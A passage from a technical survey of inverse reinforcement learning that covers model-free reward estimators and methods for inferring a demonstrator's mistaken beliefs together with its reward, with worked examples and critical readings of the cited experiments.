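Later methods use the fact that the soft Bellman equation contains T only inside an average, Σ T(s'|s, a) V(s'). For the footpath, an observer can estimate this average by averaging the values of the places where recorded walks ended. In a large state space, regression can estimate it by pooling similar states and actions. Rawat and Rust cite an early example, a 2019 method by Jain and colleagues that fits the reward by maximum likelihood, using a variant of Q-learning on sampled transitions.

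### Temporal-difference estimators

Adusumilli and Eckardt apply this idea to Hotz and Miller's method, which needs T to compute the expected discounted features that follow each action. Write h(s, a) for these. They satisfy

h(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[h(s', a')],

where φ(s, a) are the features of the reward and the expectation runs over the next state and the demonstrator's next action. Temporal-difference learning adjusts an estimate of h until the two sides agree on average over the recorded steps.

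In the simpler of their two estimators, h is a weighted sum of chosen basis functions b(s, a), such as powers of the state variables. The weights then have a formula:

ω = [ Σ b(b − γb')ᵀ ]^(-1) Σ bφ

The sums run over recorded pairs of consecutive steps, with b evaluated at the first step and b' at the second. The formula has the same structure as (I − γT^π)^(-1)R, with the observed next step in place of T. Adusumilli and Eckardt show that, if every state and action has its own basis function, this gives the same result as counting transition frequencies and solving the usual linear system. Skipping the model therefore brings a statistical gain only when the basis functions let similar states share data, and the gain depends on how well those functions can represent h.

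Their second estimator repeatedly uses the present state and action to predict the current estimate of h at the next step. They suggest 20 rounds as a default. The predictions can come from any standard method, such as random forests or neural networks.

Both estimators require every action to have at least some fixed positive probability in every state. Errors in h carry over to the reward weights. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore add a correction that removes the first-order effect of these errors, so the error in the weights shrinks like 1/√n with n observations.

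The new estimators were tested on simulated firms that decide each period whether to be in a market. The problem had seven unknown parameters and five state variables that the estimators treated as continuous, and each data set contained 3,000 firms observed for two periods. The estimators' average squared error was one-tenth that of methods that divide the state variables into cells. They also matched or beat an existing method that works only for a narrower class of problems, and the basis-function version ran three times as fast.

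Adusumilli and Eckardt acknowledge that the classical likelihood methods are more precise than theirs when the transition probabilities T are fully known, so an observer who knows T should still use it. If the observer has to estimate T, that advantage shrinks as the model of T becomes richer, and their methods eventually become more precise.

### GLADIUS

Adusumilli and Eckardt still need features in which the reward is linear. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, drop that requirement. Their method, GLADIUS, trains one neural network for the action values Q(s, a) and a second, ζ(s, a), for the average soft value of the next state. The second network takes the place of T. Training alternates between two steps:

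1. Adjust ζ to predict, from the state and action, the soft value of the state that came next. The current Q supplies these soft values.
2. Adjust Q so that the softmax policy makes the recorded actions probable and the soft Bellman equation holds for an action whose reward the observer already knows.

The inferred reward is then Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

The second network also solves a problem with single observed transitions. Suppose the town is worth 1 and the swamp −2, so the footpath's correct value is 0.7. Nine in ten walks return 0.3 more than this and the rest return 2.7 less, so the average squared error is 0.81 even though the value is right. The ferry has no such error because its outcome is certain. A program that only minimised squared errors would distort the values to reduce the error caused by the environment's randomness, and more data would not help. GLADIUS uses ζ to estimate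 this random part of the error and subtracts it.

Kang and colleagues assume that the observer knows the reward of one action in every state. They aim to recover rewards only in states that the demonstrator reaches, and the demonstrator must choose every action in those states with positive probability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* likewise limits the recovered rewards to states and actions that the data support. Under further conditions on the networks, the statistical error in Q shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions.

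The main test was a simulated version of Zurcher's problem with 20 mileage levels. The cost of running a bus equalled its mileage level, and a new engine cost 5. With data on 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's average error in the reward was 0.52 per cent. The error for Rust's method was 0.71 per cent, although it used the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the cost. Behavioural cloning fits only the choices, and when Kang and colleagues derived a reward from it, the error was 72 per cent.

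It would be surprising if ignorance of the dynamics were an advantage. The difference at 1,000 buses is within the reported uncertainty, but with 5,000 buses it is clearer, at 0.12 against 0.40 per cent. One possible reason is that GLADIUS starts with the reward of one action in every state, while Rust's method has to estimate both costs. Kang and colleagues point to the uneven data. They weight errors by how often the demonstrator visited each state and took each action, and the demonstrator rarely let mileage rise far:

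| Mileage level | Recorded decisions to keep the engine | True reward | GLADIUS | Rust's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.000 | −1.012 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −4.966 | −5.058 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −7.633 | −8.093 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.361 | −10.117 |

GLADIUS is very accurate except where there are almost no data, while Rust's method stays close to the true values throughout because it assumes the correct linear form. GLADIUS's errors at high mileages have little effect on its average error because more than 99 per cent of the decisions to keep the engine came at the first five mileage levels. But buses might reach high mileages under a new policy, and an error there could matter much more than the average suggests.

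Kang and colleagues also added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state, far too many for any table of transition probabilities. The error rose to only about 11 per cent. But these variables were random noise that affected neither the reward nor the mileage, so the experiment mainly shows that the networks can ignore irrelevant inputs. It is weaker evidence of how well they would handle many variables that do interact.

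### Classification and regression

GLADIUS trains two networks against each other's moving estimates. A simpler procedure comes from van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. It solves the linear equation that gives V, and with it every other reward, when the observer knows the reward of a reference action a₀ in every state. If that reward is zero, the equation is

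V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s') | s, a₀].

An observer who knew T would invert a matrix, but Van der Laan and colleagues use two ordinary prediction tasks. First, a classifier learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, which gives log π. Then a regression, which replaces T, predicts the current estimate of V at the next state from the present state and action. The observer puts this prediction back into the equation and repeats the regression. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of observations.

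In the example of the agent with two buttons, which presses green 90 per cent of the time, we again assume that red and B have zero reward and that γ = 0.9. If the estimate of V(A) starts at 0, it is 2.30 after the first round, 4.37 after the second and 15.0 after the tenth. It approaches 23.03, which makes the reward for pressing green 22.92, the same as the matrix inverse gives.

All of this depends on how often the agent presses red, which it seldom does. If red happens to make up 8 per cent of the recorded presses in A instead of 10, the inferred reward for green rises to about 25.2. The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities, and the repeated regressions can multiply those errors by up to 1/(1 − γ).

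The paper's coverage condition expresses the same dependence. It concerns an agent that always follows the reference behaviour, which here is pressing red. For every state and action, the agent's long-run share of time on that pair must be at most a fixed factor times the pair's share of the recorded transitions. The error bound gets worse as this factor grows. In the example, the agent would spend all its time pressing red in A. If the demonstrations start in A and last ten steps, such presses make up only about one in 90 recorded transitions, so the factor is about 90. An action that the demonstrator takes often is therefore a much better reference, if the observer knows its reward.

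Van der Laan and colleagues compared the new method with maximum entropy on three small grids. They gave every method the true transition probabilities, so the experiments don't test whether the new method works without being given T. The first version of the paper also reports inconsistent results for the grid with non-linear rewards. In the text, the correlation with the true differences in action values is 0.73 for the new method and 0.83 for maximum entropy, but in the results table it is 0.98 and 0.56. The derivation doesn't depend on these figures, but they are weak evidence about performance.

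### Using the reward after the dynamics change

A reward inferred without a transition model can still be useful for planning. Kang and colleagues point out that if only the reward changes, as when a company offers customers a discount, a program can plan with the recorded transitions and the new rewards. If the dynamics change, it needs a model of the new ones. For example, recorded walks on the old footpath don't show how often travellers will reach the town after someone builds a bridge across the swamp.

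One of the main reasons to infer a reward is to reuse it when the dynamics change, so model-free methods often only postpone modelling transitions. Adusumilli and Eckardt see an advantage in this delay, because the observer would have to model the new dynamics anyway, and leaving the old ones unmodelled prevents a bad model of them from distorting the inferred reward.

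## Inferring the demonstrator's beliefs together with the reward

An observer who drops the assumption of rational expectations allows for the traveller being wrong about the footpath. The observer must then use the same choices to infer both what the traveller wants and what the traveller expects to happen.

### Counting the unknowns

In an MDP with 10 states and three actions, a perfectly known policy supplies two free numbers per state, or 20 in all. The reward R(s, a) has 30 numbers. The demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics have nine free probabilities for each of the 30 state-action pairs, or 270 in all.

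| What the observer doesn't know | Unknown numbers | Numbers from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | 30 | 20 |
| The beliefs | 270 | 20 |
| Both | 300 | 20 |

Rawat and Rust use a slightly different formula, which also counts the discount factor and gives 321 unknowns. They too conclude that a unique answer requires further restrictions.

Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a softmax policy works with any transition function T. So if the reward is unrestricted, every belief the demonstrator might hold about the dynamics fits the policy under some reward, and an observer who knows the policy exactly still can't rule out any of these beliefs.

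If the reward depends only on the state, some beliefs about the transitions can't explain the behaviour under any reward. With 10 states and 3 actions, this restriction reduces the reward from 30 numbers to 10. But the 20 numbers that describe the behaviour still can't determine the 280 that describe the beliefs and the reward.

### Two reasons to avoid the same path

Suppose the traveller at the fork, with α = 5, takes the footpath on only 4.7 per cent of days. The footpath must then be worth −0.1 to them, compared with 0.5 for the ferry. These travellers all fit:

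| Believed chance of reaching the town | Swamp's reward | Value of the footpath to the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | −10 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | −109 | −0.1 |

The first traveller mildly dislikes the swamp and expects to end up there half the time. The last one dreads it but thinks the risk is tiny. Their choices depend on the probability of ending up in the swamp multiplied by how bad they think that would be, so believing that success is unlikely and assigning a low reward to failure can produce the same avoidance.

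Anyone who wants to help needs to know which traveller they are dealing with. If the true chance of reaching the town is 0.99, the footpath is really worth 0.98 to the first traveller, who loses almost half a unit on every ferry ride. A sign showing the correct odds would help this traveller. The last traveller already knows the odds and is right to take the ferry.

A Bayesian observer needs a prior over beliefs as well as over rewards, and the prior alone may determine the conclusion. Suppose the true chance is 0.9. The observer assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the traveller believing 0.9 and 10 per cent to their believing 0.5, and considers swamp rewards of −10 and −1.2 equally likely. A long record of rare walks eliminates two of the four combinations, leaving an accurate traveller with x = −10 and a pessimistic one with x = −1.2. Both predict the same behaviour every day, so the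 odds between them stay at nine to one however long the record grows. An observer who began with even odds between the two beliefs would end with even odds.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior of this kind in much larger problems. They estimate the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs together, and one setting of the prior controls how accurate they assume those beliefs are. Their apprentices performed robustly when they set the prior to treat the beliefs as very accurate. That is a good reason to use such a prior for apprenticeship, but an apprentice's performance is weak evidence about what the demonstrator believed.

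### Unknown dynamics with accurate beliefs

An observer who doesn't know the dynamics can still assume that the demonstrator does. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) make this assumption in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*. They write both the reward and the action values as weighted sums of features. The recorded steps determine a fixed matrix that converts reward weights into value weights, and the observer looks for the reward weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. With a uniform prior, every local maximum of this search is global. A second version fits the action values directly instead of the reward weights.

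The matrix comes from what actually happened after each action, as in the temporal-difference estimators that economists later developed. If the demonstrator expected different outcomes, the method cannot represent those expectations.

It works well within that limit. Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested it on blackjack, with 201 states and between 10 and 10,000 demonstrated games. The version that infers a reward lost less than every competing method, even though those methods were given the dynamics.

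Tossou and Dimitrakakis's experiment with tic-tac-toe is more interesting here, because the opponent's replies are part of the dynamics. The demonstrator made moves that are optimal against a perfect opponent, but faced one that moved at random. The apprentices did better than the demonstrator against random opponents and still never lost to a perfect one. Tossou and Dimitrakakis attribute this to their assumption that the demonstrator may be suboptimal. That assumption is enough for an apprentice, but an observer who wanted to understand the demonstrator would face the traveller's problem again, since cautious play can come from expecting a strong opponent or from hating to lose.

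### One likelihood for choices and outcomes

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, state the whole problem. Their observer has only trajectories and must find the reward R, the real dynamics T and the dynamics T_A that the demonstrator believes in. Each recorded step adds two terms to the log-likelihood:

log π(a|s; R, T_A) + log T(s'|s, a)

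The first term measures how well the reward R and the beliefs T_A explain the choice, and the second measures how well the real dynamics explain what happened next. R and T_A appear only in the first term, so outcomes can't help to separate them.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by setting T_A equal to T. The same transition model then has to fit both the demonstrator's choices and the observed outcomes, so the choices provide evidence about transitions that rarely appear in the data. For instance, if someone in a hurry keeps walking around a forest, the forest is probably slow to cross, even if nobody has tried it.

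The method was tested on a grid made from a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In forest, it succeeds with probability 0.3. The demonstrator likes a goal and bright cells, which are mostly roads. The observer has to estimate two reward weights and 45 transition parameters, which all cells of the same terrain share.

The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy with transition frequencies counted from the record. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately, and its advantage carried over to a second map. This result depends heavily on parameter sharing, because with only two reward weights to estimate, most of the information in the choices can go toward estimating the dynamics. At the fork, however, the single unknown x can account for anything the choices might otherwise imply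 about q.

Herman and colleagues showed that a well-informed demonstrator's choices can improve an estimate of the real dynamics. They did not test whether their likelihood can detect a false belief, and they left the comparison of T_A with T to future work.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known reward

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) splits the problem into two stages. The observer first watches a person perform tasks with a known reward and infers what the person believes about the dynamics, then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers the reward in new tasks. Reddy and colleagues remark in a footnote that their algorithm could in principle learn beliefs when the rewards are unknown, but that this is usually too difficult.

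At the fork, the observer can infer both the belief and the unknown reward if they also see the traveller choose when the reward is known. If the traveller wears the boots that make the swamp harmless, the swamp's reward is 0 and the footpath is worth q to them. A traveller who believes q = 0.9 will then take the footpath on 88 per cent of days, and one who believes q = 0.5 will take it on half of them. Once the observer knows q, they can infer x from the choices the traveller makes without boots.

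In larger problems, one task is not enough. A person who heads for a single target may simply believe that whichever button they press leads straight to it. In the MDP with 10 states, each further task gives the observer 20 more numbers, while the number of unknown beliefs stays at 270. The observer would therefore need at least 14 tasks, and even those might not give a unique answer without some restriction on the beliefs.

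Reddy and colleagues use such a restriction, which they call an action intent prior. They assume that the person expects each button to do what some button, perhaps a different one, really does. The person can then be wrong only about which button does what.

#### Simulated users

The first tests used a 7 by 7 grid with 49 possible tasks, one for each target cell. The simulated users had scrambled beliefs about the four direction buttons. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. The prior helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the scrambling differed from cell to cell.

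In a second test, a user steered a point that had inertia but believed that inertia did not exist. This belief is a simplified form of a common human error about moving objects. The algorithm recovered the belief from 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each.

Reddy and colleagues then returned to the grid to infer rewards. Maximum causal entropy failed under the assumption that the user's beliefs were true, but recovered accurate rewards with the beliefs learned in the first stage. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method had extra tasks with known rewards, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows how much those rewards contribute.

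#### Twelve people and a lunar lander

In the human experiment, 12 participants played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as nine tasks. The algorithm searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for those under which the participants' choices would have made sense. It found that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

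A program then used this model to infer where the player expected each button press to take the craft, and chose the action that would take it there. Players crashed significantly less often and landed significantly more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is good evidence that the model is useful, but not that the players believed the game was slow. People who understand the physics perfectly but can't react in time would also play as if the game ran more slowly. Participants made 18 actions per minute without help and 84 with it. Models trained on individual players also agreed with the model trained on earlier players, but a shared limit on reaction time would explain this as well as a shared misconception would. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with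 a simpler model.

The rewards in the game were known throughout, so the human experiment tested only the first stage. The evidence that learned beliefs lead to better rewards comes from simulated users, whose mistakes had exactly the form that the algorithm assumes.

### Inverse rational control

Often the demonstrator can't see the state either. A foraging animal doesn't know whether a closed box contains food, but it can estimate the probability from past visits and other cues. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation. The animal has a belief about how likely the box is to contain food now, which changes at every step, and a belief about how quickly food appears and disappears, which determines how the first belief changes.

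In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) infer both sorts of belief together with the costs and rewards. They assume that the agent understands the structure of its task and acts almost optimally on its own assumptions, but may have the wrong parameter values. They therefore need to infer only about ten parameters instead of whole tables of probabilities. The algorithm alternates between estimating what the agent believed at each moment and adjusting the parameters to make the agent's actions more probable.

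Their test case is a simulated agent with two boxes. Food is worth 1, pressing a button to open a box costs 0.3, and each of the two steps between boxes costs 0.2. The colour of a box gives an unreliable hint about its contents. The agent overestimates how quickly food comes and goes:

| Probability per step | Actual | What the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
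| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A simplified version without the colours shows how this affects the inferred cost. The agent stands at box 1, which it has just emptied, and presses the button as soon as it believes the probability of food exceeds the cost of pressing, which is 0.3. It believes the probability is 0.20 after one step and 0.34 after two, so it presses after two. An observer who assumes the agent believes the actual rates calculates 0.15 and 0.27, and concludes that the cost is between those values, which is too low.

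Wu and colleagues' algorithm recovered parameters close to those of the simulated agent from 5,000 time points. A second simulated agent, given the inferred parameters, divided its time and actions in much the same way as the first.

The remaining errors followed a pattern, however. The inferred agent was more optimistic about finding food than the real one and had a higher penalty for pressing the button. The optimism would make it press more often and the penalty less often, so the two errors roughly cancel in the behaviour. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. That is plausible with so few parameters. But because such errors can offset each other, a close match in behaviour is weak evidence about either the beliefs or the penalty, even when the observer has the right model of the task.

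### What tennis servers believe

An observer can sometimes be fairly sure of the reward. For example, a professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) use this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* to study what servers believe about their chances.

Each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body. The state includes the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of the two previous first serves. The reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely they are to win the rally if it does.

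With 324 states, an unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues cut this to 44, using 12 to describe the choice of direction and 32 for the outcome probabilities. They could then compare beliefs that would justify the observed serves with probabilities estimated freely from outcomes.

The serves were far from the best response to the free estimates. Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Djokovic, and the best strategy would have raised this to about 92 per cent if Djokovic didn't adapt. The best strategy produced a significant gain for all ten pairs in the main analysis. Because a receiver would eventually notice a predictable server, Anderson and colleagues also calculated strategies that keep some randomness, which also improved the chances of winning.

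They conclude that servers mainly misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than failing to optimise. But that conclusion depends on how far ahead the servers plan. Anderson and colleagues tried three assumptions: that the server considers only the current serve, the current point or the whole game. Here is the result for Nadal serving to Federer:

| Assumed planning horizon | Chance of winning the game implied by the inferred beliefs |
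|---|---|
| Current serve | 80.6% |
| Current point | 80.7% |
| Whole game | 64.1% |

Nadal actually won 78.6 per cent of these games. He must have been very pessimistic about his own serve if he planned for the whole game, but not necessarily if he planned one point at a time. The beliefs inferred from the same serves therefore depend on how far ahead we assume he planned, even though the reward is the same in every row.

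Anderson and colleagues prefer the shorter horizons for most pairs because these fit better, and they selected the whole-game model for only one of the ten pairs. Choosing by fit is sensible, but the fit includes the outcomes of the serves as well as their directions. A model therefore scores badly if the beliefs it assigns to the server are far from the truth, so a server who planned ahead with badly mistaken beliefs would be hard to recognise.

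### Why simplicity is not enough

The tennis study compares three ways of planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider the case where the way of planning is completely unknown. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The observer knows the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover both R and p.

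Many pairs fit any given policy, and some of them are absurd:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The agent is perfectly rational, and its only wish is to do exactly what π prescribes.
- The agent is perfectly *anti*-rational. It always picks the worst action, and it hates doing what π prescribes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't exclude the absurd pairs. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that specifies the true planner and the true reward can also compute π, by applying the planner to the reward. The shortest program for π is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the true pair. Each absurd pair needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. So all three are at most a constant more complex than the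 simplest explanation that fits, and that constant doesn't depend on the policy.

More observations don't help, because the policy π may already include what the agent would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it contains information about what counts as a mistake, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information.

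The theorem leaves some room for simplicity because it doesn't rank explanations whose lengths differ by less than the constant, and that constant depends on the programming language. An observer could choose a language in which sensible explanations are short, but the preference for those explanations would then come from the choice of language rather than from simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about how behaviour relates to what a person really wants. One might assume, for example, that people who express regret have made a mistake by their own standards. They stress that observation alone can't establish such assumptions, but that doesn't make the assumptions arbitrary. It would be unreasonable to doubt that Nadal wants to win, and every method in this section that separates beliefs from rewards relies on a similar assumption. Reddy and colleagues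 assume that people pursue the task they were given, and Wu and colleagues assume that the agent acts almost optimally on its beliefs.

### When only beliefs about the dynamics are unknown

Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument to explain why joint estimation did so badly in their comparison. The argument only partly applies, because an observer who assumes a rational agent with unknown beliefs rules out most planners.

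The Boltzmann rule excludes the agent that wants nothing, because that agent would choose at random whatever it believed. The agent that only wants to follow π remains a possible explanation, since the log-policy reward fits the demonstrator's behavior under any beliefs.

Inferring beliefs together with the reward also leaves open an explanation close to the anti-rational agent. The agent described earlier presses a green button 90 per cent of the time, where green leads permanently to B and red keeps it in A. It may like B, at 2.55 per step, and know what the buttons do, or it may slightly dislike B, at −0.14 per step, and believe that each button does what the other does. Both explanations give exactly 90 per cent in the softmax model with γ = 0.9. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state doesn't rule out either one, since both rewards already have that form.

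Beliefs about dynamics have an advantage over unknown planners because they can be true or false, and an observer has ways to find out which. The observer can ask the agent what it expects the green button to do or, better, show it what the button does. An agent that has confused the buttons will switch to red once it sees where green leads, while an agent that likes B will keep pressing green. This test also needs a normative assumption, that the agent learns from what it sees, but this is much weaker than assuming full rationality.

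The same reasoning supports a prior centred on the true dynamics. People learn from the results of their actions, so their beliefs tend to become more accurate with experience, but nothing comparable moves their preferences towards any particular reward. Zurcher's expectations about mileage, for example, were probably accurate.

The prior is least reliable for actions that people avoid. A traveller who wrongly believes that the footpath fails half the time, and takes it on 4.7 per cent of days, gets fewer than five chances in 100 days to discover the mistake. If they disliked the swamp more, they might never discover it. The observer also most needs to know whether the traveller fears the swamp or misjudges the path when explaining these avoided actions.
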